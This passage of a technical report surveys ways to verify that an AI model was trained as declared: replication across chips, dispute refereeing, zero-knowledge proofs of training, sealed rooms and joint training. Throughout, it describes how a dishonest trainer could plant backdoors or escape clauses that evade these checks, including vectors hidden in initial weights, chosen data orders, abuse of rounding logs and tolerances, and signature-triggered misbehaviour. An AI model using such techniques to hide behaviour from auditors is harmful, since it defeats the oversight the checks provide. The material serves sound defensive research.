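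The security proofs assume a system that produces a cryptographic proof that the recording program ran correctly, which is a stronger guarantee than a scrambled program provides. The measured overhead of 1.19 does not include producing such proofs. Another possibility is to anchor the record in hardware. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) used a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers, to certify which software, data and settings produced a model. Their prototype covered only fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and did not address poisoned data. Nobody outside the project had audited it.

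Even if the recording program is secure, the verifier needs to know the starting state. Liu and Sharma give the verifier the initial weights and optimiser state and assume that the trainer can't hide much in them that inspection would miss. This assumption is unsafe for a commitment, because Bogdanov and colleagues plant vectors in the first layer that are designed to escape detection by inspection. A joint seed removes the problem if training starts from random weights, but an existing model would need its own record.

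The counterparty also has to read the update program. Witnesses lets a trainer keep this program secret and proves only that it stayed the same throughout training. It does measure the program's size, which would stop a committer from hiding a complete target network in the code, but a rule that plants an escape clause could be very short.

The parties can avoid relying on secrets in the committer's machine by waiting until training ends to choose which steps to replay. In *OVIG* (2026), the trainer first publishes fingerprints of its evidence, and a public beacon or similar source then determines which intervals to check. The parties should not reveal a fixed number of choices gradually during the run because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, the trainer would know after the last choice that nobody will check the remaining steps.

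The committer then has to keep enough data to reproduce any step, and someone else has to run the replays. Xia and colleagues built a system in which an outside auditor restores a saved checkpoint and repeats the training from there. In separate tests with models of 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 repeated steps matched the originals exactly. Exact matches required the same type of chip, the same software and particular settings. Those settings and the record-keeping together made training a 7-billion-weight model 13% to 50% slower.

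## Re-running the training on a second party's machines

Repeating the whole training run is the surest way to catch a single false step. The two river states could each train the upstream state's network on their own machines, from the same code, data and joint seed, and then compare fingerprints of the final weights. If the fingerprints match, the downstream engineers know that nobody altered the network during or after the declared run, because their own run produced the same weights. They don't have to trust a log or a recording program on the ministry's computers.

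The difficulty is that two honest runs usually don't match.

### Why two honest runs differ

Computers round after every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A graphics chip splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of chip split them differently.

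Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh measured the effect in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. They trained the same networks on three types of Nvidia chip with the same software, seed and data order, and the weights drifted further apart as training went on. The gap was less than 1% of the gap between runs that used different data orders. But a counterparty that tolerates any gap lets the committer hide a change within it, as with proof-of-learning logs.

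Even random numbers generated from the same seed can differ between chips. Across five types of chip, PyTorch's standard generator gave identical numbers only when 40,960 or fewer were generated at a time. Parties with a joint seed therefore need a generator that gives the same output on both sides' hardware.

### Exact matches on one type of chip

If both parties use the same type of chip, they can choose versions of each calculation that always add numbers in the same order. Peigné and colleagues measured how much this slowed the training of a Llama language model with 7 billion weights on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Training took 1.6% longer with text passages of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), 3.9% longer with 4,096 and 8.2% longer with 8,192. Most of the extra time went into the attention layers, which relate each token to the others in the passage.

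In that test, each chip processed its own share of the data. Very large networks often need *tensor parallelism* as well, which splits a single layer's calculations across several chips. The chips must then add up their partial results at every layer, and the fastest standard method doesn't always add them in the same order when the results exceed 128 megabytes. The two settings that fix the order cut communication speed by 64% and 89%. Peigné and colleagues estimate that even the milder setting could add 6–10% to training time, although the effect may be small if the chips can calculate while they communicate. They propose a custom program that adds results in a fixed order across eight connected chips, which they think could avoid the slowdown.

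### Exact matches on different chips

Rival states may not have access to the same chips, or may not want to rely on them. Srivastava and colleagues therefore have both parties calculate with 64-bit numbers and round the results to 32 bits after each layer. The discrepancies between the chips' results are so small that rounding normally removes them. Rounding can fail when a result falls almost exactly between two permitted values. If the permitted values were whole numbers, one chip might get 2.4999 and round down to 2, while the other got 2.5001 and rounded up to 3. The trainer logs which way it rounded in such cases, and the second party copies its choices.

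With this method, every pairing of the three chip types produced identical weights. The tests covered full training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and fine-tuning of the language model GPT-2, with 117 million. The log took up at least 91 megabytes per step for ResNet-50, or about 7 terabytes for a run of 78,000 steps, although the second party needed only about 25 corrections per step.

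The log also lets a committer choose among slightly different results, about 34 million (2²⁵) for a step with 25 close calls. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant an arbitrary backdoor, since every version still comes from the declared data and settings, but they call for more research. Their published correction rule gives the committer more influence, because the second party follows the logged direction without checking that its own number was a close call. A dishonest committer could use this to influence any of the roughly 456 million roundings in a ResNet-50 step, so the second party should add that check.

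The second party might not need the log at all. When the team rounded away at least five more bits, the second party needed no corrections and the networks were just as accurate, though training took longer. A much larger run might still produce an occasional value so near a rounding boundary that the two machines round it differently, but the parties could settle those cases individually.

In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) fix the order of addition instead. Their software library, RepOps, lets a chip work on many sums at once but adds the terms within each sum in a prescribed order, so the committer has no rounding choices to make. Arun and colleagues also point out that the logging method assumes, without a guarantee, that all discrepancies stay within the extra bits.

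| Method | Chips that can match | Largest network tested | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | One type | 7 billion weights | 1.6–8.2% |
| Rounding log | Three Nvidia types | 117 million weights | 20–40% for the trainer, 30–70% for the second party |
| Fixed order of addition | Types that follow the same arithmetic standard | 1 billion weights (8 billion for fine-tuning) | 67% (126% for fine-tuning) |

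The last row gives results for Nvidia's A100 chips. On the older T4, training the model with 1 billion weights took 374% longer. RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers and one chip per party, whereas large training runs use less precise numbers and thousands of chips. For now, exact matching across different chips is practical only for fairly small networks.

### Settling a dispute

If the fingerprints don't match, each state knows whether it followed the procedure, but an outsider can't tell which one cheated. This matters if a court or a neutral state holds a deposit. It also matters to an honest committer, who could lose a deal to a false accusation.

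Srivastava and colleagues use *optimistic verification*, in which everyone accepts the result unless someone challenges it. The challenger repeats the run, and the two sides search their Merkle trees for the first checkpoint that differs. With 78,000 checkpoints, the search takes about 17 comparisons. A judge needs to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the previous one. The trainer fails the audit if it doesn't reveal a fingerprint in time.

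Even one training step of a large model may be too much computation for the judge to re-run. Arun and colleagues therefore adapt *refereed delegation*, a method from cryptography that narrows the dispute to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication.

1. The parties compare a small number of checkpoints, say 20, and find the first interval in which they diverged. They rerun that interval with 20 finer checkpoints and repeat this until they reach a single step. The reruns take less than 6% of the original computation.
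2. Each party lists the operations in that step in an agreed order, with fingerprints of every input and output. The referee finds the first entry that differs.
3. If the parties used different operations, the referee consults the agreed description of the network. If they used different inputs, the referee traces these back to the earlier operation or checkpoint they came from. If only the outputs differ, the referee repeats the operation.

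The referee needs only about a hundredth of the computing resources used to run the model. The outcome is correct as long as at least one party is honest, however many others cheat. The method suits rival states because neither has much reason to help the other plant a hidden clause. Other countries that rely on the agreement might worry that the two have colluded, and would need someone they trust to re-run the training as well.

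Mismatches can also have innocent causes. For example, chips occasionally make errors without reporting them. Peigné and colleagues cite published estimates of about one such error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, so a run of ten million chip-hours would contain between 100 and 1,000. A committer could try to pass off a deliberate change as one of these errors.

The parties to a commitment can avoid much of this problem by training at the same time and comparing fingerprints at every checkpoint. When two fingerprints differ, both parties go back to the last matching checkpoint and retrain from there. A random error is unlikely to recur, and a deliberate change gains the committer nothing if the parties continue only from weights they agree on. The parties need a referee only if the mismatch persists.

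### Comparing results that don't match exactly

When exact matching is impractical, a verifier can check whether a result resembles those of honest runs. Some of the researchers behind proof-of-learning tried this in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025). Their method, RTTD ("Replicate Training To Detect"), is for a client who rents servers from several cloud companies and suspects that some of them plant backdoors.

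One server carries out the whole training run. For some randomly chosen segments of the run, the client sends the other servers the same starting weights and asks them to repeat the training. It then compares the resulting networks in pairs by covering up parts of sample pictures and measuring how each network's answers change. Honest servers should produce networks that behave alike, so the distances between them should form a tight cluster. A statistical test flags any server whose network doesn't fit that cluster.

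In the main experiments, eight of the 16 servers were honest and the other eight each planted a different backdoor. Over 15 runs with various datasets and settings, the method classified 239 of 240 servers correctly and wrongly flagged one honest server. It also classified all five servers correctly in a small test with a language model that sorts news articles.

Jia and colleagues then gave the attackers full knowledge of the method, including the sample pictures. Attackers who trained their networks to imitate a clean network on partly covered pictures still failed to get close enough to pass. A simpler check that compared the weights directly was easier to fool, because an attacker could keep the weights close to their starting values by taking smaller training steps.

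These results don't carry over easily to a commitment between two parties. The test needs about six honest servers to be reliable, and it can fail if at least half the servers are dishonest and use the same backdoor. The counterparty could run six copies itself, but one exact copy would usually take less compute and be more conclusive.

In one of the team's examples, the run has 45 segments of 2,000 steps each. Repeating one segment on 15 extra servers adds a third to the total computation, but if only one step in the run is false, the repeated segment has only about a 2% chance of including it. Like any rerun, the method also fails to detect a vector planted in the initial weights.

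*OVIG* compares gradients, the slopes that training uses to update the weights. Before the run, the parties train honestly for a short time on several types of chip and record how much the gradients differ. They use these measurements to set limits on small, typical and large differences, with a threefold safety margin. Later, a committee replays randomly chosen intervals of the run. It calculates the gradients at the end of its replay and at the trainer's declared checkpoint, using the same batch of data, and rejects the interval if the differences exceed any limit.

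The developers measured these differences on nine types of Nvidia chip and one from AMD. Without the safety margin, at most 0.43% of honest steps failed a check. With it, the highest rate was 1.1%, which occurred when they set the limits on one dataset and used them on another.

*OVIG* also tests an attacker who knows the rule and pushes the network towards chosen wrong answers as hard as the check allows. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, the attack worked 86% of the time without any check. It also worked 86% of the time against a version of Choi and colleagues' memory test, 64% of the time against RTTD with seven servers, and never against *OVIG*. A limit on the distance between weights, as in proof-of-learning, also stopped the attack when the verifier checked single steps. When the verifier checked intervals of 2,000 steps instead, the attack got past that limit every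 time but still failed against *OVIG*. The *OVIG* developers adapted the rival methods themselves for this comparison.

When a committee of five replayed 5% of the run in intervals of 2,000 steps, total computation rose by 14.3%, not counting the initial measurements. At that rate, a committer who alters one interval escapes inspection 95% of the time. The developers also limit their security claim to changes that show up in the gradients, and exclude attacks on the optimiser's state. A clause that responds only to a secret trigger might have little effect on gradients from ordinary data. The main attack lasted only 100 steps, so the tests don't show whether changes small enough to pass could add up over a million steps.

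### Re-running the training without giving away secrets

All of these methods require the committer to show someone the training data and code. Showing the weights may matter less, because a committer often hands over the finished policy anyway. Two states could probably share river records and dam software, but an AI company would not want to give a competitor its training data, and a government would not want to give a rival its military records. *OVIG* offers no privacy during an audit, and Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if the trainer is willing to show the auditor its weights.

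One proposed answer is to let the second party's machines process the secret data without letting that data leave the room. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes such a system for monitoring AI data centres under a treaty between rival powers. The verifier's devices record fingerprints of the data centre's network traffic, while the owner keeps the underlying data. The verifier later picks random samples, and the owner loads the matching data into an *air-gapped* facility (one with no ordinary connection to the outside world) inside the data centre. Computers there repeat the work and release only an answer in a format both sides agreed in advance.

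The two sides control the building together. Guards and cameras monitor who enters and what they touch, and sensors check for hidden radio or sound signals. Neither side has to trust a chip the other side made. The owner receives a copy of everything the verifier's devices send out and can check it for leaked secrets. If the only permitted answers are "match" and "no match", even a malicious machine could leak only one bit per check, by giving the wrong answer.

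The committer could load its data and code into such a room. The counterparty's machines would repeat the training there and compare the result's fingerprint with the declared policy's. The committer could then wipe or destroy the machines.

Cankaya uses small, domestically made devices for sensitive jobs such as hashing and comparing, and separate high-performance hardware for the repeated calculations. But if the same kind of tampered chip ran both the original training and the repeat, both could contain the same hidden change, and the fingerprints would match. A cautious counterparty would want to repeat at least part of the run on chips it made itself. If those chips have a different design, the low overhead of exact matching on one type of chip no longer applies.

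Cankaya thinks monitoring should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. That budget rules out repeating the whole training run, so the second party could re-run only random samples of it. For a small but sensitive network, the parties could afford to repeat the whole run, and the building and guards would probably cost more than the computation.

The working paper is a draft that invites criticism and does not describe a working system. It also calls for an agreed procedure for investigating mismatches, so that a hardware fault does not end the treaty. A sealed room would prevent the counterparty's engineers from reading the training data, so they would have to write any search for poisoned examples in advance and have their machines run it inside.

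## Zero-knowledge proofs that the declared training took place

With a zero-knowledge proof, the two states would not need the sealed room or the second set of machines. The committer trains on its own computers, then produces a file that others can check within seconds and that reveals neither the data nor the weights. The proof covers every step, so it catches a single false step that random sampling could miss. The main drawback is that proving a training step can take the committer thousands of times as long as carrying it out.

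### What the proof asserts

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) introduced the formal notion of such proofs. Akgül and colleagues describe a version for fine-tuning that comes close to what a commitment needs. Before training, the committer publishes fingerprints of the initial weights, the dataset and the training program, which includes the measure of error, the optimiser, the step sizes and the rule for choosing batches. After training, it publishes a fingerprint of the final weights. The proof shows that the committer knows a dataset, a series of batches and a series of optimiser states that satisfy three conditions.

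- The dataset matches its fingerprint, and every batch comes from it under the declared rule.
- Each set of weights follows from the previous one by the declared update.
- The first and last sets of weights match their fingerprints.

With a joint seed, the verifier can check the first fingerprint itself.

The committer can prove a false statement only by extraordinary luck or by breaking the cryptography. Several of these systems rely on the discrete logarithm problem, which a large quantum computer could solve. This is less of a concern for a long agreement than it may seem, because the committer needs the forged proof when the counterparty checks it, whereas it can search for a planted vector for decades.

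A valid proof still doesn't rule out poisoned data. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, acknowledge this limit of ZKAudit, their system for proving how small image classifiers and recommender systems were trained.

### One training step inside a prover

Proof systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a very large prime, much as the hours on a clock wrap around at twelve. The committer therefore multiplies every number by a scale factor, say 1,000, and rounds. In the single-weight network, a weight of *w* = 3.464, a target of 5 and a step size of 0.1 become 3464, 5000 and 100. The slope is 2 × (3464 − 5000) = −3072. Multiplying by the step size gives −307,200, which includes the scale factor twice, so the committer divides by 1,000 and rounds to −307. Subtracting this from the old weight gives 3771, or 3.771 unscaled, compared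 with 3.7712 in ordinary arithmetic.

This number system has no direct equivalent of division with rounding, so the prover supplies the answer and proves that it is correct. In the method of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the prover confirms that 307,200 ÷ 1,000 rounds to 307 by showing that 2 × 307,200 + 1,000 = 2 × 1,000 × 307 + *r*, where *r* is between 0 and 1,999. Here *r* is 1,400. No whole number except 307 gives an *r* in that range, so the committer has no rounding choices to exploit.

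Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and each entry in a matrix product is a long sum of products. A method called *sumcheck* lets a verifier confirm such a sum without recomputing it. Suppose the prover has committed to a row (2, 1, 3, 5) and a column (4, 6, 1, 2), and claims that the products of their matching entries add up to 27.

1. The prover pairs the first half of each list with the second half, so 2 goes with 3 and 1 goes with 5. It draws a straight line through each pair, with the first number at *t* = 0 and the second at *t* = 1. It then multiplies each line from the row by the matching line from the column, adds the results and sends the verifier the formula 14 + 18*t* − 19*t*².
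2. The verifier checks that the values at *t* = 0 and *t* = 1, which are 14 and 13, add up to 27.
3. The verifier picks a random number, say *t* = 3, for which the formula gives −103. At that point on the lines, the row has shrunk to (5, 13) and the column to (−5, −6). The prover now has to show that their products add up to −103.
4. They repeat the procedure. The new formula is −25 − 45*t* − 8*t*², and its values at 0 and 1 add up to −103. The verifier picks *t* = 2, which gives −147. Each list has now shrunk to a single number, 21 and −7, and their product is indeed −147.

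If the prover had claimed 28, it would have needed a false formula in step 1. Two different formulas of this kind agree for at most two values of *t*, and a real verifier chooses from about 2²⁵⁴ values. The claim would therefore almost certainly remain false through every round, and the final multiplication would expose it. A sum of a billion terms needs only 30 rounds. The verifier can check a whole matrix product at once by asking for a random weighted total of its entries.

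The verifier never sees the original lists. It gets the last two numbers, 21 and −7, through a *polynomial commitment*. Like a hash commitment, this fixes a list in advance, but it also lets the prover show what the list shrinks to for given random choices.

Sumcheck can't handle functions such as exponentials directly. For these, the parties publish a table of all valid pairs of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. Suppose the table contains 1, 2 and 3 and the prover used 2, 2 and 3. The prover first commits to how often it used each entry. The verifier then picks a random number β, and the prover shows that 1/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 3) equals 2/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 3). If the prover had also used a 4, which isn't in the table, the left side would include 1/(β + 4) and the two sides would differ for nearly every β.

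A table for every possible exponent would be enormous, so provers split the exponent into digits. For example, *e*⁻³⁴⁷ is *e*⁻³⁰⁰ × *e*⁻⁴⁰ × *e*⁻⁷, which takes three tables of ten entries instead of one table of a thousand. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses five digits and tables of 65,536 entries for *softmax*, the function that turns a language model's scores into probabilities.

The prover also has to commit to the intermediate values, including every layer's output and every slope, because each calculation must start from the result of the one before. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, but it can run on a single 80-gigabyte chip because it handles one layer at a time.

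The verifier doesn't need to be online, because the prover can replace each of the verifier's random choices with a hash of everything the prover has committed to so far. The prover can't predict this hash before making those commitments.

Finally, the prover links the steps. Each step's proof includes fingerprints of the state before and after the step, and the fingerprint after one step must match the fingerprint before the next. In the system of Akgül and colleagues, the proof for one step is about 220 kilobytes, so 10,000 would fill 2.2 gigabytes. To avoid this, the prover replaces each pair of proofs with a single proof that both are valid, and repeats this until one is left. Combining 10,000 steps took 8.7 minutes on four graphics chips. The final proof for a run is about 4 megabytes, and a laptop checks it in under a fifth of a second.

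### What existing systems can prove

*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) extended these proofs to networks with millions of weights. It handles ReLU units by splitting each input into its size and its sign, then using the same sign to check both the output and the slope. Once the prover has committed to the intermediate values, it can combine similar calculations from many layers and training steps and prove them together, rather than working through them in order. For an eight-layer network with 10 million weights and batches of 64 images, proving an update took less than a second on a graphics chip. A run of 78,000 such updates would take less than 22 hours to prove, which would be acceptable for a dam network.

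Other systems are much slower. Garg and colleagues' method covers logistic regression, a simple statistical model. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran it for a model with about a thousand weights, and it took 10 minutes to produce the proof and an hour to prepare the commitments. Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), handles deep networks, but at its reported speed the same 78,000 updates would take more than two years. Kaizen also lets the trainer decide during the run how many steps to take. Engineers can use this to stop when progress levels off, but a committer could use it to stop at whichever version it liked best, so the parties should fix the number of steps in advance.

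The systems for language models reduce the amount of training computation they must prove by using *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the existing weights and trains only small matrices added to them. Liao and colleagues' system, now called VeriLoRA, does this for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Akgül and colleagues also use LoRA in Verifiable Fine-Tuning, but they don't report the size of their model.

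| System | Network | Time to prove one step | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Image classifier, 10 million weights | 15 minutes, plus 4 for commitments | 1.6 MB |
| ZKAudit | Image classifier, 3.5 million weights | 5.5 minutes (one picture) | 9 KB |
| VeriLoRA | Language models, 3–13 billion weights, mostly frozen | 2–4 minutes, plus 3–9 for commitments (one text) | 136–233 MB of commitments |
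| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Language model of unstated size, mostly frozen | 17–31 seconds | 4 MB for the whole run |

VeriLoRA ran on one Nvidia A100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and Verifiable Fine-Tuning ran on two to four chips with 80 gigabytes each. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues rented ordinary cloud computers and put the cost of an audit at as little as $108 for an image classifier and $10 for a recommender system.

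VeriLoRA's developers estimated that proving a training step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured ratios of 5,000 for texts of 64 tokens and 11,100 for texts of 2,048 tokens, using a model with 7 billion weights. With the longer texts, each step took 253 seconds to prove. A run of 10,000 such steps would take about four minutes to train and 29 days to prove on one chip. Once the prover has the checkpoints, it could prove different steps on several chips at the same time. But each of these steps uses only one text, and steps with normal batches would take longer.

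Repeating the training run takes far less computation than producing a zero-knowledge proof of it. If the two states are willing to show each other their river data, the downstream engineers can repeat the run with roughly as much computation as the original took. A proof is worth the extra computation only when the data must stay secret or when many outsiders want to check the run without repeating it.

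The fine-tuning proofs also don't cover how the starting model was trained, so the counterparty would need a separate proof of the original training. Peigné and colleagues think such a proof is achievable, but none of these systems provides one.

### Batches chosen in secret

Verifiable Fine-Tuning has two modes for choosing batches. In public mode, the verifier works out the batches from a shared seed, and the trainer uses the Merkle tree to show that the examples belong to the dataset. In private mode, the trainer hides which examples it used and proves only that they all belong to the dataset and that no category exceeds an agreed quota, such as 600 medical texts in each pass through the data. Private mode adds about 6% to the proving time.

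As it stands, private mode is unsafe for a commitment. The trainer chooses the secret random number that determines the batches and never reveals it, so a committer who runs the training could try many numbers until one produced a data order that planted an escape clause, as in Shumailov and colleagues' attack. A quota on categories wouldn't prevent this.

The committer can keep the batches secret without being able to choose them. To do this, it takes a random number from a coin-flipping protocol like Blum's and proves, without revealing the number, that the batches follow from it. In many cases public mode with a joint seed would be enough, because it reveals only the positions and fingerprints of the examples, not their content.

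Liao and colleagues leave this problem to others. Their proof starts after the trainer has sampled the batches and filled the add-on matrices with random numbers, so the proof doesn't show where either came from.

### Which version of the network the proof covers

AI chips normally train with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, while the proofs use scaled whole numbers. Xia and colleagues note that developers today train and run their models in floating point, then convert a copy to whole numbers for the proof, so the proof certifies only that copy.

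In the single-weight example, the two versions differ by 0.0002 after one step. Jia and colleagues found when they repeated training that such differences grow over a long run, so the counterparty can't assume that a proof for the whole-number version roughly covers the floating-point one. A dishonest ministry could prove an honest whole-number run and then install a floating-point network that contains a clause.

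The counterparty should insist that the ministry install the certified network itself and run it with the same whole-number arithmetic. If the counterparty has the weights, it can confirm this by comparing fingerprints. If the committer keeps the weights secret and runs the policy itself, it would also have to prove that each decision came from the certified network. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, knew of no system that linked proofs from the raw data to a model's answers.

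Training in whole numbers reduces accuracy somewhat. Models trained with Verifiable Fine-Tuning were 2–3% worse on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues improved accuracy by up to 11% by rounding to the nearest number instead of always towards zero. Higher precision also helps but takes longer to prove. When they raised the scale factor from 4,096 to 32,768, the proving time for one picture rose from 47.5 to 328 seconds. Xia and colleagues suggest designing models to run in whole numbers from the start, so that the ordinary run would produce the values the proof needs.

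A proof can also include a tolerance, which carries the same dangers as in a proof-of-learning log. Akgül and colleagues approximate softmax and accept a new weight if it falls within a margin that allows 0.003 by default for the approximation, plus an amount for rounding. If the margin applies to every weight at every step, as their description implies, the allowance for the approximation alone would let a committer move a weight by up to 30 over 10,000 steps. Their system rejected runs in which they had changed the step size or an optimiser setting, but it would accept a shift within the margin. It would be safer to make the approximation part of the declared procedure and require an exact match, as the rounding test above does.

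Errors in the proof software can be worse than a loose tolerance. Xia and colleagues tested a reworked public version of zkLLM, a system for proving a language model's outputs, and found that proofs still passed after someone changed the weights, because the code did not tie the proof to the weights' values. The counterparty's engineers would have to check that software as carefully as the training code.

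### Proofs about the finished network only

Much of the computation goes into proving thousands of separate training steps, so some researchers prove a property of the final weights instead. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) prove that the finished model is close to the best possible model for the declared data. They also chose this approach because a proof of the steps doesn't stop a trainer from biasing the model through its choice of random seed.

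This works for *convex* problems, in which the error forms a bowl with one lowest point. In the single-weight example, the squared error is lowest at *w* = 5. If the trained weight is 4.99, the slope there is 2 × (4.99 − 5) = −0.02. The slope changes by 2 for each unit of *w*, so the lowest point is 0.01 away. A verifier can learn this distance from the slope at the final weight, however many steps the training took. Tan and colleagues show that a model close enough to the optimum behaves like the optimal one.

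With such a proof, the committer can gain little by choosing the order of the data for a convex model, because every honest run ends near the same point. The permitted distance still has to be very small. If a model multiplies each of a million readings by its own weight and adds up the results, moving the weights by a Euclidean distance of 0.01 can change the sum by as much as 10 when each reading is about 1.

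A larger gap is in the parts of the model that training doesn't change. In Goldwasser and colleagues' random Fourier network, the first layer is frozen, and training the rest is a convex problem for the usual measures of error. A committer could plant a backdoor in the first layer, find the best possible weights for the rest of the network given that layer, and truthfully prove that they are optimal. The backdoor would still work, so even a convex model needs jointly generated random numbers.

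A deep network's error has no single lowest point. Many different sets of weights give almost the same error, and some of them may contain an escape clause. Liang and colleagues therefore prove only how well a language model does on test texts. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so the trainer can't prepare the model for them. The trainer then proves the model's average error on those texts. The auditor can also ask for other scores, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests.

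This takes much less computation than proving the training. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, the proof took 41 to 59 seconds, plus a one-time commitment to the weights that took two to three and a half minutes. For a model with 13 billion weights, the proof took 131 seconds. These are totals for operations that the team timed separately on artificial data, not times for a complete proof of a real model.

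The method would not expose a hidden clause, because the auditor doesn't know which trigger to include in the texts. Liang and colleagues warn against reading the certificate as a guarantee of a model's safety or origin. The method also adds nothing for a counterparty who already has the weights, since they can run the same test themselves.

### The parallel with private training

Privacy researchers have met a similar problem. *Differential privacy* protects the people whose records are in a training set by ensuring that adding or removing any one record barely changes the probability of getting any particular model. Trainers usually achieve this by limiting how much each record can affect the weights and then adding random noise. The guarantee is about the probabilities of all the models the procedure could have produced, so nobody can confirm it by examining one finished model.

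Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues point out in *Confidential-DPproof* that an audit after training can show that a model leaks at least a certain amount of information, but not that it leaks no more. They propose producing a certificate during training instead.

*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) proves that some audits can miss a complete failure of privacy. In these audits, an auditor submits datasets to a training service and examines the models it returns. A dishonest service can reserve a small part of the dataset for a digital signature. If it finds a valid signature there, it returns the training data itself or a model trained without privacy protection. Otherwise it trains honestly. The auditor can't forge the signature, so the auditor only sees honestly trained models. The construction closely follows one by Goldwasser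 and colleagues.

A counterparty that only tests a policy on inputs is in the same position as this auditor. If it also had the weights and the code, it would notice a component that checks signatures, but it could still miss a pattern planted through the random numbers. Bell and colleagues conclude that a verifier has to check the training process, and they look for a more efficient way to do so.

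Their method trains in stages, each using a smaller part of the data than the one before. At each stage, the trainer searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped error function and adds noise to the result. Without following the search, the verifier checks that the slope at the end of each stage is close to zero, which uses each record only once, and that the trainer drew the noise honestly. For logistic regression on a dataset the size of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, this took 3 hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for Shamsabadi and colleagues' method.

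This approach combines a proof about the result of training with a proof about the process. The verifier doesn't need to check the optimization steps, because the convex training problem has only one solution. It does need to check how the noise was generated, because a dishonest trainer could choose numbers that only look random. In a deep network, different optimization paths lead to different networks, so the committer would have to prove every step.

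## Secure multiparty training and training inside sealed hardware

A committer that trains the network on its own machines can watch the weights change at every step, even if it later has to prove each step was correct. The two river states could instead train the network together using *secure multiparty computation* (MPC), in which several parties compute a joint result without seeing each other's inputs or the intermediate values. The ministry could contribute its river data without showing it to the downstream engineers, and neither side would see the weights during training.

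### Calculating with numbers that nobody can see

MPC relies on *secret sharing*. Suppose all numbers wrap around at 100, so that 106 counts as 6. To share the number 6, its owner keeps a random number, say 31, and gives the other party 75. The two shares add up to 106, which counts as 6. Neither share alone reveals anything about the shared number, which could still be any number from 0 to 99. Real systems wrap around at 2⁶⁴ and scale fractions up to whole numbers, much as zero-knowledge provers do.

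Adding shared numbers takes no communication. If the parties also share 7 as 58 and 49, each adds its own two shares. The ministry gets 89 and the engineers get 24, which add up to 113, or 13 after dropping the hundreds.

Multiplying is harder because the product depends on combinations of both parties' shares. The usual solution is a *Beaver triple*, which consists of two random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c*, all secret-shared in advance. The table shows the shares for multiplying *x* = 6 by *y* = 7.

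| | Ministry's share | Engineers' share | Secret number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 31 | 75 | 6 |
| *y* | 58 | 49 | 7 |
| *a* | 80 | 35 | 15 |
| *b* | 22 | 87 | 9 |
| *c* | 91 | 44 | 35 (135 wraps around) |

1. Each party subtracts its share of *x* from its share of *a* and announces the result. The ministry announces 49 and the engineers announce 60, so both learn that *a* − *x* is 9.
2. They do the same with *b* and *y*. The ministry announces 64 and the engineers announce 38, so both learn that *b* − *y* is 2.
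3. Each party takes its share of *c*, subtracts 9 times its share of *b*, and subtracts 2 times its share of *a*. The ministry also adds 9 × 2 = 18. The ministry gets −249, which wraps around to 51, and the engineers get −809, which wraps around to 91.
4. These are shares of the product, since 51 + 91 = 142, or 42. The parties keep them secret and use them in the next calculation.

The announcement in step 1 doesn't reveal *x*, because neither party knows *a*. The parties must use a fresh triple for every multiplication. They can generate triples together, which is slow, or get them from a *dealer*, an outsider who takes no part in the training.

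Other operations require many multiplications and comparisons. The parties have to convert a shared number into shared bits and exchange several rounds of messages just to find out whether it is positive. Softmax needs a maximum, exponentials and a division. Normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard spread, divides by a square root. Adam, a widely used optimiser, also divides by a square root for every weight it trains. An ordinary chip spends little time on these operations, but in MPC they take up most of the time.

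*SecP-Tuning* (2025) breaks down the running time for RoBERTa-large, a language model with 24 layers, on texts of 512 tokens. Softmax took 75% of the time, and the optimiser and the backward pass, which calculates the slopes, together took 73%. The two figures overlap because the backward pass also involves softmax. Softmax takes a smaller share with shorter texts, since its work grows with the square of the text's length. In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same model on sentences averaging 17 tokens. Most of their communication went into GELU, a smoothed version of the ReLU, and normalisation needed little.

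### What joint training adds to verification

The parties can draw the random numbers inside the protocol. Each side picks a number at random and uses it as its share. If the ministry picks 77 and the engineers pick 65, the shared number is 42, and neither side knows it. The shared number is random as long as at least one side chose at random. The parties would still have to turn these numbers into draws from the bell curve without revealing them, which adds some work.

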